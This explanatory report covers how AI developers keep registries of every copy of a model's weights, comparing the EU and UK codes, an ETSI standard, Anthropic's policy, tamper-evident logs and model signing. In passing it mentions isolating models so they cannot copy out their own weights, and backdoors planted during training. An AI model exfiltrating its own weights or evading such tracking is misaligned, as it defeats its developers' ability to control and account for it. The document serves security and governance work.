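# Registries of frontier AI model weights: how completely they can track copies, and what mandates without a statute can enforce

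## What a weight registry is and what a non-statutory mandate is

A weight registry is a developer's internal record of every device and location that holds the weights of a given AI model. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that a model learns in training. A large language model has billions of them, and anyone who has the file containing them can run the model. Seventy billion weights at two bytes each take up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Copying the file leaves the original in place, so the owner can lose control of the model even though they still have it. Weights can be in many places at once, unlike most things that governments and companies register, such as aircraft or radioactive sources.

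The European Union's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI includes such a record among its protections for unreleased models. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes the record as a "secure internal registry of all devices and locations where model parameters are stored".

During training, a developer saves the weights at intervals so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. Each saved state is a checkpoint, and the model the public eventually uses is one checkpoint out of many. A copy is any instance of the same weights, stored or loaded, including the file in the main archive, the backup, and the numbers in the memory of each machine that answers users' questions. A derivative is a model made by altering another model's weights. Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, specialised set of data), merging (combining the weights of several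 models) and quantising (storing each number less precisely to save memory) all produce derivatives.

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing a single bit of the file changes the code, so two files with the same hash are for practical purposes identical. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) note in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that a hash authenticates a file but doesn't show how it was produced. An outsider can check ordinary software by rebuilding it from its source and comparing hashes. This doesn't work for model weights, because small differences in processor scheduling and rounding add up over millions of training steps, and two runs of the same procedure end in different weights. This makes it harder to check a training run for tampering, but it helps with tracking copies. Nobody will produce the same file independently, so if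 a file with a registered hash turns up on a stranger's server, someone must have copied it.

### The life of one model

Larch is an imaginary model with seventy billion weights. Its developer trains it for two months on a large cluster of processors, and the training software saves a checkpoint about every five hours, making nearly 300 by the end. Most are of little use to the developer a week later, but any from the last stretch of the run would be useful to a thief. A record at this stage holds each checkpoint's hash, the time, the training run that produced it, the storage system where it sits, and the people and programs with permission to read it. The developer has to note the circumstances of the run as it happens because, as Cesarano and Monperrus observe, nobody can reconstruct them afterwards by running the training again.

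Engineers then convert the chosen checkpoint to serve users' requests. They quantise it from two bytes per weight to half a byte, which cuts the file to 35 gigabytes, and compile it into the format their serving software reads. The result keeps the name Larch, but it has a new hash and can give slightly different answers. The record therefore needs an entry that links the new hash to the old one and names the tool and settings used. Such conversions usually give the same output from the same input, so an inspector can repeat the step later to confirm the link.

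Suppose the developer runs Larch on 400 machines in three data centres. Each machine loads the weights into memory and keeps a file on its own disk for quick restarts, and each data centre has a central store and a backup. That makes 806 copies of one version of one model, and the number changes by the hour as machines start and stop. For each copy, the record would list the machine, the site, the version and the times of arrival and removal. A backup should have a more careful entry than the copy in a machine's memory, which is lost when the power goes off.

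Next, a partner company wants to offer Larch from its own cloud. The developer sends the weights and records the partner's name, the contract, the hash of the files sent and the partner's confirmation of what arrived. From then on, the partner makes copies on machines that the developer may have no right to inspect. Unless the partner reports those copies, the developer's record will show only one entry for hundreds of them.

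After a year or two, the developer either releases Larch or retires it. Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026) explains that an open-weight release makes the final parameters public so that others can download, run and often fine-tune the model. Such a release need not make the model open source, a term that traditionally also covers the materials for rebuilding the system. The registry can record the release date, the licence and the hashes of the published files, but not the copies that strangers make afterwards. Retirement is easier to record because the developer stops serving Larch, perhaps keeps one archived copy, and records who is responsible for it.

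Deletion comes last and depends on all the earlier entries, because a backup that was never recorded will not be on the list for erasure. Staff have to erase every remaining copy, including backups, and record what they erased, when, how and who checked. They have to keep these records after the weights are gone, because questions about a deleted model tend to come later.

Derivatives can branch off at any of these points. Some fine-tuning methods leave the base model unchanged and train a small add-on file, called an adapter, which works properly only with the exact checkpoint it came from. A merged model has several parents. In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a larger one's outputs. Cesarano and Monperrus count distilled models among a checkpoint's derivatives, but the narrower meaning of "derivative" given above excludes them. A student can learn from outputs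 alone, without anyone touching the original file, so a record of where the weights are would not reveal the distillation.

### Three things called a registry

Much confusion comes from the word "registry", which AI engineers, security staff and lawmakers use for different things.

For an engineer, a model registry is software that helps a team choose which model to use by managing versions and showing which are ready. Examples are the MLflow Model Registry and the Hugging Face Hub, the main public site for sharing models. Cesarano and Monperrus describe such registries as the route by which trained models reach everyone downstream. An entry reads, in effect, "Larch, version 3", and is the same whether there is one copy of that version or 806.

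The weight registry is the developer's record of where the copies of a model's weights are. It may take names and hashes from the engineers' tool, but each of its entries describes a single copy.

A government's model registry is a list of models and the companies responsible for them. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, propose one for frontier models, meaning the most capable of their time. Developers would register a model before deploying it and review the entry twice a year. The entry would cover the developing organisation, the model's size, the computing power and data used to train it, its open-source status, test results and the security standards that protect it. The paper's summary of these contents doesn't include the number or location of copies. To reduce developers' work, the proposal would also let a company group its models into families and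 keep full information only on the most capable ones. That is sensible for a regulator who wants to know which models exist, but it would make the registry useless for finding a stray copy of a minor version.

Governments had started such lists by 2024, according to the survey in the same report. New York City's list covered algorithmic tools that its own agencies used, and it began with a mayor's executive order in 2019. China required providers of certain algorithms to file basic details within ten days of publication. The EU's AI Act provided for registration of systems in high-risk uses. The American scheme came closest to covering weights. President Biden's 2023 order called for reports on who owned a model's weights and what protected them, but not on where the copies were.

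### What a weight registry is for

The most obvious purpose of a registry is to help notice theft. It lists the places where the weights should be, so a copy found anywhere else is a reason to investigate. A registry does not detect copying by itself, and it is useful for this purpose only if the list is close to complete. If a quarter of the legitimate copies are missing, security staff will investigate false alarms and eventually stop checking.

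A registry also lets a developer withdraw a faulty model, because it records where the copies went. The fault may be a backdoor that an intruder planted during training, or illegal material in the training data. Cesarano and Monperrus note that the Stanford Internet Observatory found 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Many models were derived from Stable Diffusion, and they write that nobody could list them all.

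A registry with small gaps is still useful for dealing with theft, but proving deletion requires a more complete record. A court, a customer or a regulator may want assurance that a model is gone, and a developer can only show that it erased the copies it knew about. If the registry missed even one copy, the model may still exist.

The remaining purpose is to assign responsibility. McKernon and colleagues compare model registration with company registration, which requires each company to name an agent who can receive legal papers, so that anyone who wants to sue knows where to start. A weight registry can do something similar on a smaller scale by naming a custodian for each copy, so that an inquiry into a leaked copy begins with a specific person.

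The developer has more reason to support some of these purposes than others. Its weights are worth a great deal of money, so it already wants to detect theft. It has much less reason to produce evidence that would help an outsider show it failed to delete something, or that a leak came from its own staff. A full list of locations would also help thieves find the weights. McKernon and colleagues raise this concern about sensitive information in government registries generally, and it is more serious for a list of where the weights are, so anyone who requires a registry has to decide who may read it.

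### Degrees of legal force

The table lists the main possible sources of a requirement to keep a weight registry, roughly in order of increasing legal force.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who can act on a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Company policy | Staff, through their employment | Management and the board, who can also rewrite the policy |
| Public pledge | The signatories, as a matter of honour | Customers, investors and the press; a consumer-protection agency if the pledge was deceptive |
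| Government policy or executive order | Government departments and agencies | The head of government, who can also withdraw it |
| Contract | The parties to it | The other party, in court or by ending the deal |
| Code tied to a statute | Developers under the statute, who may follow the code or show compliance in another way | The authority that enforces the statute |
| Statute | Everyone within its scope | The authority or court that the statute empowers |

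A non-statutory mandate is a requirement that a government or company states as compulsory but that no legislation contains. A statutory duty is set by legislation, or by agency rules made under legislation, and a public authority or court can enforce it. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) use three simpler categories of legislation, regulation and voluntary standards. They group American executive orders with agency regulations, while granting that the two work differently. That difference matters here because an agency rule draws its force from an act of the legislature, while an executive order may or may not.

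Pledges show how the weaker kinds of mandate work in practice. On 29 September 2026 the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising internal controls, internal checks on those controls, outside auditors and oversight by a board committee. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and President Trump called it "morally binding". It can still have legal effects. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is already investigating several AI companies under existing law, and a company that breaks a public promise may give such an agency grounds to act. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) adds that voluntary commitments can, over time, shape expectations of reasonable conduct, even for companies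 that never signed.

Many executive orders put no duty on any company, though they sound more forceful than pledges. The same law firm gives a clear example from the same day in September, an order that directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". It imposes no obligations on private parties and carries no penalty.

A contract can be more binding than an order, but only on those who signed it. If Larch's developer and its cloud partner agree that the partner will log every copy, the developer can sue if the partner fails to do so. A member of the public harmed by a leaked copy generally cannot sue under that contract.

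The EU's arrangement is closer to legislation, because its voluntary Code of Practice is backed by the binding AI Act. The European Commission ties the code's Safety and Security chapter to Article 55 of the Act, which covers the most advanced models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), providers may demonstrate compliance by other suitable means, and from 2 August 2026 the Commission can demand information, seek access to models or order recalls. A developer can therefore decline to keep the registry that the code describes, but it then has to satisfy the Commission in some other way.

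Statutes can impose duties on companies directly. California's SB 53 requires developers of advanced AI to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Whether a statute helps with tracking depends on what it requires, and a duty to publish a framework is quite different from a duty to count copies.

One document can mix these types. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), the Biden order mentioned above, opens by invoking the president's authority under both the Constitution and the laws of the United States. Most of it gave instructions to government agencies, but its requirement that companies report on their largest models relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute, which gave that requirement some statutory force while the order stood. A new president then revoked the order, and a further order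 in the Federal Register (2025) directed officials to review everything agencies had done under it. The 1950 statute remains, but a requirement imposed under it by executive order lasts only as long as presidents choose to keep it.

Companies can also feel unable to refuse a voluntary scheme. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary system for government scrutiny of frontier models before release. By October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was calling the result a "de facto" licensing system, although the administration had not published the framework. A developer in that position may well comply, but no one can point to a text that settles what it is required to do.

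Schuett and colleagues argue that policymakers should not rely on self-regulation for frontier AI, because market incentives lead developers to spend too little on safety and because other people bear part of the harm from an accident. This argument partly applies to weight registries. The developer pays for the registry, while other people bear part of the harm from a leak. But the weights are also a valuable asset to the developer, so it might keep a decent registry without being required to.

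One question is how complete such a registry can be, meaning what share of all existing copies it can list. If Larch has 1,000 copies and the registry lists 990, it is 99 per cent complete. The ten missing copies may be forgotten files on serving machines, or one of them may be on the laptop of someone who left last month. The developer cannot calculate the percentage without some independent way of finding copies that the registry missed. The other questions are whether developers will keep a registry when the duty to do so has no statute behind it, who would find out if they did not, and what anyone could then do about it.

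## What codes, standards and company policies ask developers to record

The most explicit request for a weight registry is in the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. Independent experts wrote the code, and the chapter came out on 10 July 2025 alongside chapters on transparency and copyright. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way for companies to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. A company that follows it may still have to prove more, because under the chapter's objectives adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

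### The registry measure in the EU code

Appendix 4.2 of the chapter lists six objectives for protecting weights and gives a means of reaching each one. The first is "accountability over all copies of stored model parameters across all devices and locations", through a secure internal registry of those devices and locations.

The objective refers to copies, but the means of meeting it refers to the places where they are stored. Suppose an engineer leaves three copies of Larch in different folders on one server. A registry of devices would list that server once, so a colleague who later deleted two of the copies could believe that none were left. Samwald and colleagues want signatories to interpret every measure in light of its purpose, which is to reduce large-scale risks. On that reading, a developer should also count the copies, but the wording doesn't clearly require it.

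"Stored" is also ambiguous. Of Larch's 806 copies, 400 are in the memory of serving machines. One point in the appendix refers to "temporary storage" in memory, which suggests that these copies count, but another covers weights in use separately. A developer that counted only the copies on disks and in archives would list 406 and could call the list complete.

The appendix leaves the contents of the registry to the developer. It doesn't mention hashes, dates, versions or custodians, and it sets no interval for updating the entries or for comparing them with a search of the developer's storage. The next part of the appendix does set an interval for a similar task, requiring developers to check at least every six months which people and programs have permission to access the weights.

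The appendix also makes no exception for machines that belong to someone else, so the registry seems to include the cloud partner's copies of Larch. But the appendix doesn't tell developers to write contracts that require partners to report those copies.

### The measures around it

The other five points in Appendix 4.2 reduce either the number of copies that escape the registry or the harm those copies can do.

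One of them calls for access controls on every device that stores weights, with an alert when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device (one that the company's IT staff don't control). An employee who copies Larch to a personal laptop should set off the alert. An employee who copies it to another company server may not, so that copy has to be reported to the registry in some other way. The measure also depends on the developer knowing which devices store weights, and a forgotten server is likely to have neither the access controls nor the alert.

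Encryption limits the damage from copies missing from the registry. The appendix calls for encryption of at least 256-bit strength in storage and in transit, with the keys in a Trusted Platform Module, a chip built to stop other software from reading them. A thief who takes an encrypted disk without the key can't run the model. Under the appendix, developers should decrypt weights only into memory that empties when the power goes off, so that no readable file remains on the serving machine. Where appropriate, they should also use confidential computing, in which the processor shields data from the rest of the machine while working on it.

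The last point restricts entry to data centres and other sensitive sites and adds regular inspections for unauthorised people or devices. This is the only measure in Appendix 4.2 that involves looking for things that are not on a list. An inspector might find an unfamiliar drive plugged into a rack, but would be unlikely to notice an extra file on an approved drive.

Under other parts of the appendix, developers should run background checks on staff who could access unreleased weights, limit the number of people with direct access, and isolate models so that they cannot copy out their own weights. Developers should also install software on all networks and devices to detect suspicious activity. This software could detect an unusually large transfer, which would give the registry's keeper a reason to ask where the file went.

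### Which weights the EU measure covers

The chapter applies only to models that pose "systemic risk". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the current threshold at more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic) during training. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each token, or fragment of a word, in the training data. Larch has 70 billion weights, so it would cross the threshold at about 24 trillion tokens. The code's registry provision would not apply to a version trained on 15 trillion tokens, even though its file would be the same size.

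For a model above the line, the commitment lasts until the developer makes the weights publicly available for download or securely deletes them. "Unreleased" therefore refers to the weights, not the product. Even if millions of people paid to use Larch through a website, its weights would count as unreleased as long as nobody outside could download them.

The duty to track the weights ends once the developer publishes them. That is reasonable for the public files, but the developer may keep other versions of the model private, including one without the safety training. The chapter's glossary says "model" can mean a particular version, depending on context, so a careful developer would keep the private versions in the registry.

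The commitment also exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download, and the glossary treats each version separately for this comparison. Many of Larch's 300 checkpoints could therefore be exempt, because a model halfway through training may well be weaker than one already free to download. If a stronger open-weight model appears two years after Larch's launch, the finished model also becomes exempt, and the developer no longer has to account for its copies under this commitment.

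The exemption makes sense if the worry is theft, because a thief gains little from stealing a model that is worse than a free one. It makes much less sense for deletion, because a court may order a company to erase a model over the data used to train it, regardless of how good rival models are. By the time such an order arrives, the model may be old enough to be exempt, and the developer may have stopped updating its entries. The commitment also gives no test for "less capable", which leaves room for argument. For example, a model could be weaker than a free rival at most tasks but stronger at designing proteins.

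Under Measure 6.2, a signatory may depart from the listed means, for instance because its computer systems work differently, if the alternative achieves the same objective. It must justify the alternative in the Model Report, which it gives to the EU's AI Office before putting a model on the market. A developer could, for example, keep all its weights on a few sealed machines that cannot export files, and argue that this design accounts for every copy without a separate list. It would still need some way to account for copies, because the objective still applies. Signatories may also introduce the security measures in stages as a model becomes more capable.

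The European Commission lists five of the largest developers, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as signatories of the whole code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the registry commitment. Meta is not on the list, so it has made no promise under the code to keep a registry.

### The British code and the European standard

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* came out on 31 January 2025, about five months before the EU's code, and applies much more widely. It has no computing-power threshold and covers almost any organisation that builds or runs an AI system, except academics whose systems will never be deployed. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, but the code is voluntary, so even the requirements bind only organisations that decide to follow it.

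The code's fifth principle tells developers, operators of AI systems and data custodians to keep a "comprehensive inventory of their assets", including how the assets depend on one another. They also need processes and tools to track the assets, authenticate them and control their versions. The glossary doesn't define an asset, and the principle doesn't say that two copies of the same model are two assets, so a single entry reading "Larch, version 3" would arguably cover every copy. On weights, the code adds only that developers shall put "proportionate protections" in place where the weights could be confidential.

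The British text is stronger on transfers of models between organisations. The inventory duty also applies to operators, so Larch's cloud partner would keep its own inventory. Developers shall also publish cryptographic hashes for the model components they make available to others, which the partner can use to check that it received the right file. A separate provision calls for an audit trail of the operation and life cycle of models, datasets and prompts. The code probably doesn't cover websites that only host other people's models, since it excludes organisations that offer models without developing or deploying them.

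Under its rules on disposal, titled "Ensure proper data and model disposal", an organisation that transfers a model to someone else shall securely dispose of the asset. One that decommissions a model shall "securely delete applicable data and configuration details". That wording doesn't mention weights, backups or proof, so a company could follow it and still keep an archived copy of Larch.

The government had always meant the code to become an international standard. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, finished a technical specification in April 2025 and turned it into a full European Standard that December (*Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)*, 2025). The trade association techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* describes the standard as building on the British code and on earlier guidance from British and American security agencies.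 The standard keeps the code's thirteen principles, including the fifth, on tracking assets, and the thirteenth, on disposal.

National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting standards. Adoption doesn't create a legal duty for developers, but customers can write a standard into their contracts more easily than a government code. ETSI has also published guidance on assessing whether a system conforms to the standard. An assessor using it to examine an asset inventory would be checking the developer's record from outside, which few of the other arrangements provide for.

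### What companies promise in their own policies

Frontier developers also publish safety policies, which set out what they will do as their models become more dangerous. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July describes itself as a voluntary framework. It treats the theft of model weights as a possible cause of catastrophe, because someone with the file could make the model help with a biological weapon with none of the company's safeguards to prevent it.

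Most of the policy's promises about weights concern protecting them. Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its "ASL-3" protections, a set of security controls and defences against misuse. For more dangerous models, it recommends that the whole industry reach roughly the fourth level on a security scale from the research organisation RAND, but it declines to commit to the industry-wide recommendations on its own. It argues that if a cautious company stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace of development.

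Anthropic's planned measure that comes closest to a registry is an "eyes on everything" state for internal development, which goes with the threshold for models that can automate research. Anthropic plans to gather logs of all critical development activities in one place and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders. These logs would record events, whereas a registry records where copies are at a given moment. Someone could work out which copies exist and where by adding every logged copy and subtracting every logged deletion, as long as the logs had captured them all. The policy's table of planned measures doesn't include that calculation or an inventory of copies.

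Anthropic may still have a registry. The policy states that it doesn't cover every obligation and that the company deals with further legal requirements in separate documents. Anthropic has also signed the EU code, which commits it to a registry or an equivalent. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI have made the same commitment, whatever their own policies contain.

A company can meet the EU measure without mentioning it in its published policy. The EU code requires only a "high-level description" of security measures in a company's framework, according to METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, wrote this template for developers who want to satisfy both the EU code and California's SB 53. The August edition summarised the protections for unreleased weights as encryption, limits on unmonitored access by staff, and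 defences against insiders. A reader could not tell from that summary whether the company counted copies of its weights.

The table compares the texts on the three points that matter most for tracking.

| Text | Record of copies | Protection of weights | Evidence for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, by Samwald and colleagues | Registry of devices and locations, or a substitute with the same objective | Encryption, access controls, alerts and site inspections | Model Report to the AI Office; a public summary where necessary |
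| UK government code | Inventory of assets, with no mention of separate copies | "Proportionate protections" for confidential weights | Hashes of components that the developer shares |
| Anthropic policy | Central logs of critical development activities; no inventory of copies among the planned measures | ASL-3 protections, with a higher level recommended for the industry | Risk Reports, published with redactions |

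Anthropic's Risk Reports are supposed to describe the state of its protections, so they could in principle include evidence about how it tracks copies. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of these reports and approve the reviewers, who could ask about copies. Under the company's policy, the more detailed goals in its safety roadmap are "not hard commitments".

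### National registries and the case for regulating companies instead

Developers' internal records don't show a government which models exist. In 2023, Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national registry of large AI models to provide that information. In 2024, McKernon and colleagues proposed the registry design described earlier, which includes a twice-yearly review.

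The EU code sets a similar schedule. Signatories update the Model Report for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and sooner if something important changes. Six months is a sensible interval for facts such as a model's size or the computing power used to train it, but the number of copies can change within an hour, so an entry in a government registry could give only a dated figure. Even so, if each entry gave the number of copies on the day of the review and the date when the developer last searched for unlisted ones, officials would have some idea of how well the company was keeping track, and a thief who broke into the database would not learn where the copies were.

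Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in 2025 that rules should apply to companies rather than to models. Their argument has some force for weights, because a single project like Larch produces hundreds of checkpoints and several converted versions. A regulator who wants a list of models has to decide which of these deserve an entry. A computing-power threshold is a crude way to choose, because distillation can produce a capable small model with far less computation.

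Security also depends more on the company than on any one model. The same staff, storage systems and passwords protect everything the developer owns, so a company with poor controls is likely to lose track of all its models at once. A rule for companies would cover archived checkpoints as well as the latest product. It is also far easier to identify a company, such as OpenAI, than to decide how much a model has to change before it counts as a new one.

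Advocates of a registry reasonably answer that weights don't stay with the company that made them. Partners receive copies, thieves may take them, and a bankrupt developer's creditors may sell them. Under a rule that applied only to a few large developers, Larch would go untracked once a small cloud company received it, and that company might never be big enough for the rule to cover. Whoever investigates a leak also needs to know which model leaked and which copy it came from, and a company's name doesn't identify either.

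The two sides disagree less about weights than about AI regulation in general. A law could put the duty on the company and still require it to organise the record by model and by copy. The EU code already combines the two approaches somewhat, since companies sign it but its security measures depend on each model's capabilities. It also lets a developer cover several related models in one report. Anthropic likewise suggests that one analysis might cover a broad category of models, and that regulators should try to spare smaller developers. For weight tracking, it seems better to make companies responsible for keeping records and to have them record each copy individually. The drawback is that small holders of copies would still need some duty, even if only to report back to the developer.

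### Who can check that the record exists

Under the EU code, the AI Office receives a description of a signatory's security measures in the Model Report, without redactions unless national security law requires them. It doesn't automatically receive the registry, but it can ask for evidence that the company is following the chapter. Companies publish summaries for the public only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they may remove anything that would weaken security, which would obviously include a list of where the weights are.

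Outside inspection of the registry is possible under the code but far from certain. Appendix 4.5 provides for independent security reviews "if internal expertise is inadequate", so a company with a strong security team could argue that it doesn't need them. If a reviewer produces a report, the developer should include it in the Model Report as far as confidentiality allows. But reviewers assessing security in general might never test the registry, and neither the EU's code nor the British one calls for a search for copies missing from the developer's own list.

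Incident reports could also reveal a good deal about a registry that failed. If someone steals a model's weights in a serious security breach, a signatory has five days to send the AI Office a first report that includes the events leading to the theft. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. However, the five days start only when the company learns of the breach, and it may never notice the theft of a copy it had forgotten.

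A developer's published documents might not show how well it keeps its registry. One developer could sign the EU code, describe its registry accurately to the AI Office and publish a careful safety policy, even though the registry is a spreadsheet that nobody has opened since the launch. Another could keep an excellent registry but never mention it in public, for fear of helping thieves. To tell the two apart, someone would have to compare their registries with the machines that hold the weights.

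## How a developer's registry works and how complete it can be

A developer can track copies of its weights better by logging every event in which a person or program creates, copies, converts or deletes a weight file than by keeping a list with one row for each copy. It can then derive the current list of copies from the log. A list kept without a log would go out of date whenever someone moved a file, and once staff had overwritten a row, nobody could find out where that copy had been before.

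### What an entry contains

The developer gives each checkpoint an identifier, such as "larch-0287", and computes a hash of its files. People sometimes attach an identifier to the wrong files, and the hash exposes the mistake because it is computed from the files' contents. Exact copies all have the same hash, so each copy also needs its own number, a location and a named custodian. A custodian who is leaving the company has to hand over their copies to someone else first.

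| Event | What the entry records |
|---|---|
| Create | Identifier, hash, training run and storage location |
| Copy | The source copy, the new copy's number, its destination and who or what made it |
| Convert | Hashes before and after, with the tool, its version and its settings |
| Move | Old and new locations, and confirmation that the old file is gone |
| Load | The serving machine, with start and end times |
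| Release | The recipient or public site, the licence and the hashes of the files |
| Delete | The copy's number, the method and the person who checked |

Moving a file between two machines usually means copying it and then deleting the original. If the deletion fails, the registry shows one copy when there are two.

Software should write the entries wherever possible. If the company's copying tool cannot finish a copy until the registry has accepted an entry for it, nobody has to remember to make one. But this method covers only the copies people make with that tool.

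Hashing also takes time. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that the largest models exceed a terabyte, and that every round of fine-tuning, quantising or pruning (removing some of the weights) requires a new hash and a new signature. The paper proposes hashing and signing on the graphics processors that run the model, because ordinary processors are too slow to do this at every stage.

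### A registry in use

Few organisations publish the details of their records, but the AI Training Platform Team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute did so in *SLAI T-Rex* (2026). The team further trained DeepSeek's V4 models, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion weights, on planning problems such as scheduling and transport. The institute built the registry for its own work, without DeepSeek's involvement.

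The system covers two rounds of training, conversion to a standard file format, deployment and evaluation. At the end of each stage, software writes a manifest, a small structured file that lists the paths, the important settings and the earlier stage the work started from. One copy stays beside the output and another goes into a central registry. If the registry is unavailable, anyone who opens the weights folder can still see where the weights came from.

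The team wanted each stage to record its details as soon as it finished, because people forget and settings change. It also identified a model's version by the manifest in the weight folder rather than the name of a running service, since engineers can put new weights behind an old name.

The registry also grades its links. A link gets the best grade when one stage has read the manifest that the previous stage wrote. It gets a lower grade when the software has only matched file paths, for example when the second round of training loaded a checkpoint from the place where the first round had saved one. Where there isn't enough information, the registry marks the link as missing. Such grades are sensible for any weight registry, because an investigator needs to know which entries are guesses. A path match could be wrong if someone had overwritten the checkpoint between the two rounds. Comparing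 hashes would show whether this had happened, but the team mentions neither hashes nor signatures in its description.

Staff can add old experiments later by pointing the software at existing folders. Evaluation works without a manifest, but the scores then have no automatic link to any weights. Such gaps are likely wherever a step works just as well without the record.

The system is meant to explain test scores, so it records how one model was derived from another. If an engineer copied a whole folder, the manifest would be copied too, but the central registry would gain no entry because none of the five stages would have taken place. To track copies, a developer would have to add copy, move and delete events itself.

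### Protecting the log from later changes

A log is poor evidence if the people it might embarrass can edit it. An append-only log accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. The usual way to enforce this is to include in each entry a hash of the previous one. If someone alters entry 500, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 501. Updating entry 501 to match changes that entry's hash, which breaks the match with entry 502, and so on to the end of the log. The person or program that makes an entry also signs it with a private key, so others can check who made it.

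Someone who controlled the whole system could still rebuild the chain from entry 500 onwards. To guard against this, the developer can deposit the latest hash with an outsider every day. The outsider cannot tell from the hash where the weights are, but a rewritten log would no longer match the deposited hashes.

Parts of this already exist for ordinary software. *Sentry* (2025) describes how Sigstore, a widely used signing system, ties each signature to a user's verified identity and records it in a shared log that anyone checking the software can consult. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif proposes a similar system for AI, in which each stage from the training data to the model's answers produces a signed record that refers to the previous one.

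These techniques protect entries that someone has made. If nobody logs a copy, entry 501 follows entry 500 as usual and every hash matches.

### What a signature on a model proves

Signing a model uses the same mathematics as signing a log entry, but the signature covers the model's files. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for it. The signing program hashes every file in the model's folder, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer (which splits text into fragments for the model). It lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest with a private key. The signature is kept in a separate file, so the model itself doesn't change.

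A recipient checks the signature with the signer's public key, hashes the files again and compares the results with the signed list of hashes. If the signature is valid and the hashes match, the files are the ones the signer listed. The signer can hash portions of very large files separately, according to the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025).

CoSAI treats a signature as a claim by the signer. The claim may be that a model has a certain hash, came from a certain process, or has some property such as a test score, and each claim carries the words "as attested by identity A". The signature shows that A made the claim and that nobody has altered it since. A could still be mistaken or lying, in which case the recipient's remedy is to stop trusting A. CoSAI wants producers to sign early because an insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and its publication.

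Some companies already sign their models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Signature checking has lagged behind. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that operators still have to set it up by hand at the point where a server downloads a model.

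A signature does little to show where copies are. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) notes that if a publisher uploads the same signed file to two sites, the signatures are identical, so they don't show which site a download came from. By the same reasoning, a stolen copy of Larch would pass the check as easily as the original. CoSAI lists detecting unauthorised distribution among the benefits of signing, but its example is a company passing off its own model as another company's, which is a question of authorship.

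Signatures are more useful to a weight registry as receipts. When Larch's cloud partner confirms what arrived, it can sign the statement, which should give the hash, date and storage location. If the two companies later disagree about whether the transfer took place, Larch has evidence that doesn't depend on its own log.

### Why conversion breaks the link

A quantised copy of Larch has its own hash, so if an engineer makes one without logging it, a search for Larch's registered hashes will miss it. Recognising the copy would require examining the weights themselves.

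An inspector who finds such a file might try to repeat the conversion and compare the results. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) tested how often outsiders could do this, using the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories that offer models in GGUF, a format for running quantised models on ordinary computers. Of the 198 repositories that could be assessed, none recorded everything needed to reproduce its file bit for bit. All of them lacked a record of the build environment, meaning the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings used for the conversion software, because GGUF has no field for it.

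Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce four-bit files from four repositories that disclosed their other inputs. Using only the published information, they reproduced none of them. They then supplied two missing details. One was a compiler setting that controls whether the processor rounds once or twice when it multiplies and adds. The other, needed for some of the models, was the exact precision used for each part. With those details, seven of eight files matched bit for bit on the x86 processors common in servers, and five of eight did on ARM processors.

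A developer is in a much better position than an outsider because it runs the conversion itself. It can hash the output immediately and log the tool's name and compiler settings. It should also keep the calibration file, a set of statistics that guides the rounding, because Liu and Tsai could not get a matching file when they recomputed it. They found one compiler setting that produced identical files on all the platforms they tested, with a negligible loss of quality, but it is not the default.

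### Copies that are hard to list

Copies on serving machines are harder to track than converted files, which stay where someone put them. Serving copies come and go with demand, and a crash can leave a file on disk after the machine has dropped out of the log. Logging every load produces many entries of little interest. The developer could instead log a group of machines and state a rule, such as that each machine wipes its disk before it restarts. The registry is then accurate only if the rule holds in practice, so someone has to test a sample of the machines.

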